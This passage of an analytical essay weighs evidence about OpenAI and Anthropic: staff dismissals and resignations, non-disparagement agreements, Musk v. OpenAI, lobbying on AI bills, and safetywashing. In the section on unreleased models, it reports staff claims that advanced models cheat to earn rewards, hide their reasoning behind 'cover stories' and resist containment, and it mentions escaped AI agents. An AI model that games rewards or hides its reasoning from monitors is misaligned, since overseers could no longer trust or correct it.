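The agreements also change what outsiders can learn from people who leave quietly. Suppose a departing employee is equally likely to have serious worries or none, and that half of the worried ones would speak out if they were free to, but only 5 percent would if they might lose their shares. Silence from an employee who is free to speak lowers the probability of serious worries from 50 percent to 33 percent. Silence from one whose shares are at risk lowers it only to 49 percent. Outsiders could therefore learn almost nothing from the lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May 2024.

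Anthropic had also used such agreements in some severance packages. After Oliver Habryka raised the matter publicly in 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged them. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people with safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request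 was the hardest to grant, because a company would have to trust employees to judge when the other channels had failed.

The letter made general claims about the industry, which are hard to confirm, but Kokotajlo also gave the *New York Times* a specific example that could be checked. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after investigating further. The incident mostly reflects on Microsoft, but its confirmation gives outsiders a reason to take Kokotajlo's other factual claims more seriously.

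### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a four-page letter about the dismissals. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

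Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Each of the three gave a separate account of what happened.

| Researcher | Role | Researcher's account | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside investigator | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally | His messages to METR and the rules he worked under |
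| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it | Her request to IT and a log of what she opened |
| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials, and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests | The materials before and after he edited them |

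OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust." It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose which acts broke which policies.

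Both sides have therefore made public claims without releasing documents that could support them. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private to protect the employee or avoid a lawsuit, so OpenAI's vagueness is only weak evidence that it lacked good grounds. Privacy is a weaker reason than usual here, though, because the researchers made the allegations public. The researchers have given more detail, but they also have their reputations to defend.

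It looks suspicious that two of the three had helped investigate one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures. A company that wanted to discourage candor might well fire such people. But employees whose job is to share information with outsiders have far more opportunities to break rules about sharing it, so even if OpenAI enforced its rules fairly, people like Korbak would be at greater risk of dismissal than someone who never spoke to METR. A better comparison would be with employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. The dismissals would look much worse if OpenAI usually warned those employees instead of firing them.

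The three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, which had reported on the subject in September. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An unexplained dismissal can frighten staff even if the company had good reasons for it, because they can't tell which conduct to avoid. If OpenAI's remaining safety staff are afraid to speak, their silence is weaker evidence that they have no concerns.

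OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for giving the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. He said the company had also accused him of leaking for sharing a planning document with outside researchers to get feedback. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

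In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*). In all these disputes, OpenAI blamed the employee's conduct and the employee disputed its account. That might be a pattern of retaliation, but journalists are much more likely to cover the firing of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson, so we can't tell from the published cases whether OpenAI treats critics differently.

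### Leaving Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

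Coxon left Anthropic after four months and would have received his first shares after six. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes him saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could in principle benefit from damage to Anthropic. But he criticized both companies equally, and he left the industry instead of joining a competitor. His OpenAI shares might also have made it easier to give up Anthropic's, so it is hard to judge how much he sacrificed without knowing how much money he already had.

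Coxon reached a large audience, but his evidence about Anthropic's conduct is limited. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners." He also thought that an excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

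Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

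Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether someone who accepts them should keep working at Anthropic, so Coxon's resignation doesn't show that the company was hiding something. It counts against the theory that warnings of extinction are only a sales technique, because he repeated the warning after giving up his financial reason to give it. But it also shows that someone who shared Anthropic's view of the danger and had seen its work from the inside didn't think its argument for continuing was good enough.

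Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic earlier, in February 2026, gave a much vaguer warning. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises," which Gizmodo noted he did not name. Even if Sharma gave up a great deal by leaving, a reader can't infer much about Anthropic from a warning that would apply equally if he had worked elsewhere.

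### Staff who doubt that models can be released

Most worried employees do not resign. In November, Mills reported for Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that many people at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

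Her sources gave some technical reasons. Models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hid it or produced a "cover story." Employees at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would widen the gap that OpenAI's step-by-step releases are meant to keep narrow. Several feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

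An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us." The spokesperson gave the example that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to do more security work. A delay is better evidence than a promise, but its value depends on how long it lasted and what else the security work was for, since Anthropic also needs to protect its models from theft.

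Two dozen is a lot of sources, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and an outsider can't tell how many of the sources worked at each company or whether they formed their views independently. Anonymity protects them from retaliation, but also from embarrassment if they are wrong, so corroboration matters more than usual. Hubinger had already written under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," and Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on training. So executives openly accept much of what the anonymous employees said about the danger. Outsiders have less evidence on whether those executives would put safety ahead of profit.

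### Reading the number of departures

It can be unclear whether someone quit or was pushed out. When Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI, left in February 2026, they posted friendly farewells, but Musk suggested that he had pushed them out (Tech Brew, 2026). A departure is more informative if the person explains it, accepts a loss, and describes something that others can check.

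An account may have some of these qualities and lack others. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific, and reporters found support for it, but he joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation. He may also have moved because he considered Anthropic more responsible. His move is a reason to rely on the parts of his account that others confirmed and to discount his general comparison of the two companies. Coxon did not join a competitor, but he made no specific allegation of misconduct that others could confirm.

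Few departures can mean that most employees agree with the company, or that those who disagreed have already left. Suppose half of a 32-person safety team doubts the company's plans, and half of the remaining doubters leave each year. If nobody else leaves and the company replaces no one, departures fall from eight in the first year to one in the fourth, because only two doubters are left when the fourth year begins.

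| Year | Doubters who leave | Doubters remaining | Share of the team with doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 16 | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6% |

In this example, departures fall from eight a year to one because fewer doubters remain, even though the company has changed nothing and each remaining doubter is as likely to leave as before. Someone who saw only the departures might conclude that the company had dealt with its critics' concerns. To avoid that mistake, an outsider has to count departures over several years and find out who declined to join.

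In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who left, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but if his estimate is roughly right, a quiet year afterward would have been poor evidence that its safety staff were satisfied.

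Support from the people who stay can be misleading too. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Many no doubt thought the board had acted badly, but they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Brundage signed the letter and left less than a year later.

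### Musk v. OpenAI

Former employees usually have to describe what executives said in private, but a lawsuit can produce the executives' own words. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. They replied that they had never promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company.

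Some former OpenAI staff sided with Musk on the nonprofit's role, though not necessarily on his other claims. In April 2025, 12 of them asked the court to accept a brief describing how OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to recruit people who might otherwise have gone to Google or Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that former employees and outside experts also urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. If recruits accepted jobs partly because of the nonprofit, OpenAI benefited from its commitment to nonprofit control much as Anthropic benefited from its promise to pause.

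The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* contrasts Brockman's testimony that OpenAI's mission was his top priority with notes in his private journal about how best to get a billion dollars for himself. He told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In another journal entry, from November 2017, Brockman wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawyers had taken the journal out of context.

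Brockman wrote the journal for himself, with no audience to impress, so it is better evidence of his motives than his testimony. It shows that he was thinking about his own wealth while the founders were deciding how to structure OpenAI. This doesn't prove that he was indifferent to the mission, since many people want to be rich and also want their work to do good. But he had a large personal stake in a question with no clear answer, and motivated reasoning is most likely in those conditions. The entry about lying is closer to evidence of cynicism, because it shows that he saw a possible conflict between what the founders were telling Musk and what they might do. That entry concerns OpenAI's legal form, though, not its arguments for building or releasing models.

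Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified about that decision. Several witnesses, including both of them, described concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Toner had said in a 2024 podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions. If this is true, it affects whether outsiders can rely on his public statements about safety. OpenAI answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

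Sutskever, who had also voted to fire Altman, explained why in a deposition before the trial. He acknowledged writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." But he testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. The directors had read his memo, so their concerns were not fully independent of his.

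A polite farewell can leave out serious criticism. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the board crisis and not long after he had accused Altman of habitual lying in the memo. In his farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. He may have changed his mind by then, since he had publicly regretted his part in Altman's firing, but he also still had a financial interest in the company.

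The trial revealed more about money and trust than about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want it to become a debate about the dangers of AI, and she barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who testified as an expert, from using the word "extinction." The evidence was also awkward for Musk. He had once called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting for warning that a race to AGI could be unsafe. He argued in court that the profit motive was dangerous in AI, but he was developing AGI at his own for-profit company, and in 2025 he had led for-profit investors in a $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets.

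On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so the allegations made at trial remain unproven and the result doesn't prove that the leaders kept their word.

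*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared global warming forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. It found that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method. They predicted average warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade and were at least as good as those of independent researchers. During much of the same period, the company publicly emphasized how uncertain climate science was and cast doubt on the models. ExxonMobil has rejected the charge that it misled the public, and the executives who made the statements may not have believed their scientists. Still, the records make it possible to compare the company's internal forecasts with its public claims about the same question. Brockman's journal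 doesn't allow that comparison for AI safety, which would require dated internal estimates of how likely a model was to cause serious harm, together with what the company's leaders were telling the public and regulators in the same months.

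## What the companies asked of lawmakers

When companies say they can't slow down alone, they usually mean that less careful rivals would overtake them. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pause commitment. A law that stopped every company would remove that problem, so people who sincerely believe the argument should want binding rules for the whole industry, including rules that would burden their own company.

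### From "we can't stop alone" to rules for everyone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing alone would cost a company $10 billion because its customers would leave for rivals. If a law made every developer pause, the company would keep its customers and lose only $3 billion in delayed sales. Leaders who think the added safety is worth $5 billion to them will refuse to pause alone but support the law. Leaders who refuse to pause alone and also oppose the law apparently value the safety at less than $3 billion, so competition doesn't explain their refusal.

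The companies might have other reasons to oppose a particular law. It could be too badly drafted to add much safety, or it could bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. But these are objections to specific provisions, and a company that raises them can propose better provisions.

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should campaign for stronger rules more actively than it has. They accept that the political environment made this hard. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote in early 2026 that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely." That was a fair description of Washington at the time, but what companies ask of lawmakers affects how likely regulation is.

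According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Signing it required almost no sacrifice from a company, because it asked for tools and not yet for limits.

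### Altman's two testimonies

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a license away from a company that broke its safety standards. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 from automatically counting as "high risk" under the European Union's AI Act.

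Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if America adopted a European-style system in which companies needed approval before releasing AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous." He wanted a light federal framework in place of many different state laws.

A license is a form of prior approval, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Altman could say that the facts had changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek had almost caught up by 2025, so an American licensing system would have had more drawbacks and given less protection. But AI had also become more dangerous, and within about two months OpenAI released a model with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Altman's audience had also changed. In 2023 senators of both parties were looking for ways to regulate AI, while in 2025 the committee's chairman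 and the White House were trying to prevent regulation.

OpenAI risked little with either answer, because Congress was not close to passing a licensing law either time. The answers are much weaker evidence of its sincerity than its positions on bills that might pass.

### Three state bills

California's SB 1047 nearly became law in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risks, adopt safeguards, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

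OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when lawmakers proposed it.

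Preferring federal rules is reasonable, since 50 different safety laws would be a nuisance even for a careful company. But OpenAI's preference would have been more convincing if the company had been asking Congress for something comparable. That summer it endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis but relied on voluntary standards.

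Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed new agency and to stop the state from penalizing companies for inadequate safety practices before any catastrophe had occurred. Under its proposal, a company whose model caused a catastrophe would be liable, and the quality of its safety plan would count for or against it in court. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked best, so the law should give companies a reason to find out rather than prescribe particular practices.

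That is a serious argument, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's warnings about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Legislators made many of the changes. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Its main requirements, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, are that the largest companies publish their safety protocols, report the most critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, before the legislature's final vote. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom, without naming SB 53, to propose that California treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. After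 Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it was investigating whether Elon Musk was behind groups that had supported him in court. Whatever the subpoena's purpose, small organizations could reasonably conclude from it that opposing OpenAI might be expensive.

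New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred the largest developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported it and asked Congress to follow.

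| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the strongest version would have cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Possible bans on releasing models, and lawsuits |
| SB 53 (California, law) | Sought exemptions for companies meeting other standards, then welcomed it | Endorsed before passage | Mostly disclosures they already made |
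| RAISE Act (New York, law) | Supported the final version | Criticized the original, supported the final version | Possible bans on releasing models, and larger fines |

The companies became more supportive as the bills required less of them. Anthropic's August letter on SB 1047 is the riskiest position in the table, because the governor had not yet decided whether to sign and the bill still created real legal exposure. But Anthropic gave its support only after asking legislators to weaken the bill, and it hedged even then. Endorsing SB 53 was much less risky, since the company was already publishing a safety policy.

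Anthropic can still claim some credit for these laws. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that these became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. Anthropic's founders had predicted that a company at the frontier could influence rivals and governments in this way.

### The charge of regulatory capture

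In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens newcomers more.

If complying with a safety law cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 percent of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had by June 2026, but 20 percent of the revenue of a startup that takes in $100 million a year. A cynical market leader might gladly pay that much to burden its smaller competitors.

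Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same $20 million would be less than 4 percent of revenue. A company trying to keep startups out of the market would have wanted a lower threshold. Supporting the bill also antagonized an administration that could, and later did, do Anthropic a great deal of harm.

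Sacks's charge of regulatory capture therefore doesn't fit SB 53 well. But companies can also capture regulation by accepting a mild law to prevent a stricter one. Outsiders can look for this by checking whether a proposal would stop states or regulators from imposing stricter rules.

In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to shield companies from state AI laws. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on those laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium set it apart from OpenAI and meant accepting more regulation than it might otherwise have faced.

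### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI and opposes those who favor strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

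Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's, in 2025. A national framework could in principle be strict. But the choice to oppose Bores is informative, because he had written one of the few laws that would have bound every frontier developer selling models in his state. Someone who wanted binding rules and only disliked his bill might have spent the money promoting a better one.

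In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Anthropic announced the donation 12 days before it dropped its pause commitment, so by then it was at least funding advocacy for the kind of rules it said it needed.

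Both donations were small relative to the donors' resources. Anthropic's was about 0.14 percent of its annualized revenue that month, and the Brockmans' was less than 0.1 percent of the $30 billion stake Brockman later described in court. Anthropic's donation also brought it favorable publicity among the researchers it wants to hire. The donations are better evidence of which policies the donors preferred than of how much they would sacrifice to get them.

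Spending on lobbyists is even less informative, because disclosure forms list the bills a company discussed but not whether it tried to strengthen or weaken them. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Four months later, *Politico* obtained a confidential draft of the federal law Anthropic wanted.

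The draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine companies and their models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

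Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how the order could harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

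The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and barred the department from ever setting standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had supported.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. Hashim also found parts of it better than the leading bill in Congress, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the supply chain label and the export controls on its models, Anthropic had good reason to want judges involved, and a company can want protection from arbitrary enforcement while sincerely wanting strict safety rules.

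Fear of arbitrary officials explains the court hearing, but not the self-certified evaluators or the one-sided list of harms. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

The draft also differed from Anthropic's current scaling policy, which recommends that all developers of highly capable models make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. That recommendation puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the draft would have required the government to show that a model was about to cause a disaster. Anthropic had explained that it couldn't follow the recommendation alone, and a federal law was its chance to make every developer follow it.

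Political conditions don't explain the gap well. In February, Anthropic blamed a climate hostile to regulation. By October, after a summer of escaped AI agents and warnings from employees, Congress was much more willing to act, but Anthropic's draft was in important respects weaker than a bipartisan bill introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates had been "viscerally angry." After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that its language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

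This is the episode that best fits the accusation Sacks had made a year earlier. The draft bill would have replaced state laws with a milder national one that regulators could not tighten. The episode is also reasonable evidence of motivated reasoning, because a company that had just suffered from government power wrote its own worries into the bill in more detail than the public's.

### The proposals in Congress

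The July bill was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required the largest developers to manage risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, it would also have created a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

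OpenAI announced in September that it supported parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party audits. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) also described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Audits would expose OpenAI to some embarrassment, so its support is some evidence that it is sincere. But the bill also offered relief from state laws, which OpenAI had wanted since at least 2025, and the company was likely to face outside scrutiny anyway after the attack on Hugging Face.

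Safety groups wanted more than either company had offered. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked, at minimum, that the government rather than the companies set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states keep the power to go further. Anthropic's draft met only part of the demand for audits. Senator Adam Schiff was more generous about the industry's intentions, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation."

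In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which most voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. By early December, lawmakers had put forward three proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. None overrides stronger state laws.

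| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators that certify themselves | By convincing a court that catastrophe is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent organizations | A new regulator could block it, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval every advanced model would need |
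| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it for being unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, OpenAI would presumably have owed Hugging Face damages. The act would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which makes it the closest proposal to the joint slowdown many AI executives say they want. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Jack Clark has suggested that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027, before those measures would take effect.

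Each proposal gives a company something specific to accept or refuse. Trahan's revision removed the national standard that made her original bill attractive to OpenAI, so continued support would suggest that the company wanted the audits themselves. Schiff's bill would create roughly the licensing system that Altman requested in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. In early December, Altman and Brockman published a new call for standards to keep people "in control of the future," and requiring approval before release is one way to enforce such standards. When Anthropic stopped promising to pause, it gave the lack of rules for everyone as its reason, and the SAFE AI Act would create those rules.

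Endorsing a bill costs a company something only to the extent that the endorsement helps it pass:

expected cost = cost of the law to the company × increase in its chance of passing

If a mandatory slowdown would cost a company $3 billion and endorsing the bill raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, the endorsement's expected cost would be $30 million, not much more than Anthropic's political donation. If the bill reached a close vote and the endorsement added 20 points, the expected cost would be $600 million. In early December the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, so praising it had a low expected cost. That cost will rise if the new Congress takes the bill up, and a company that praised the draft might then start asking for amendments.

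## Outside checks for safetywashing

A company that praises a strict bill that has little chance of passing gets some credit for responsibility while giving up almost nothing. Critics call this kind of practice safetywashing. The word spread in 2022, when two writers posted similar essays about it, one on LessWrong and one on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing," which Jay Westerveld coined with reference to hotels that put up notices asking guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. The notices weren't false, since reusing towels does save water. But it also saved the hotels money on laundry, and Westerveld complained that profit was often their real objective.

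People use "safetywashing" in two senses. One is labeling capability work as safety work, for example by presenting better instruction-following as progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The other is using an association with safety to improve a company's reputation. A company might set up a safety team and feature it in interviews but give it little power. Even if the team's research were excellent and correctly labeled, the public would still be wrong about the company's priorities.

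Outsiders have to find out what the work improves to catch a false safety label, and look at how the company handles its promises and staff to catch an empty association with safety. One forum reader doubted that flimsy technical claims would fool well-informed people, but thought the association could help a company even when the claim was absurd, because few people have time to criticize every minor AI company.

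Either kind of safetywashing can be unintentional. Writers on "ethics washing," a related charge, describe a range from people who don't know any better, through people whose good intentions slipped, to people who lie brazenly.

### Separating safety scores from capability scores

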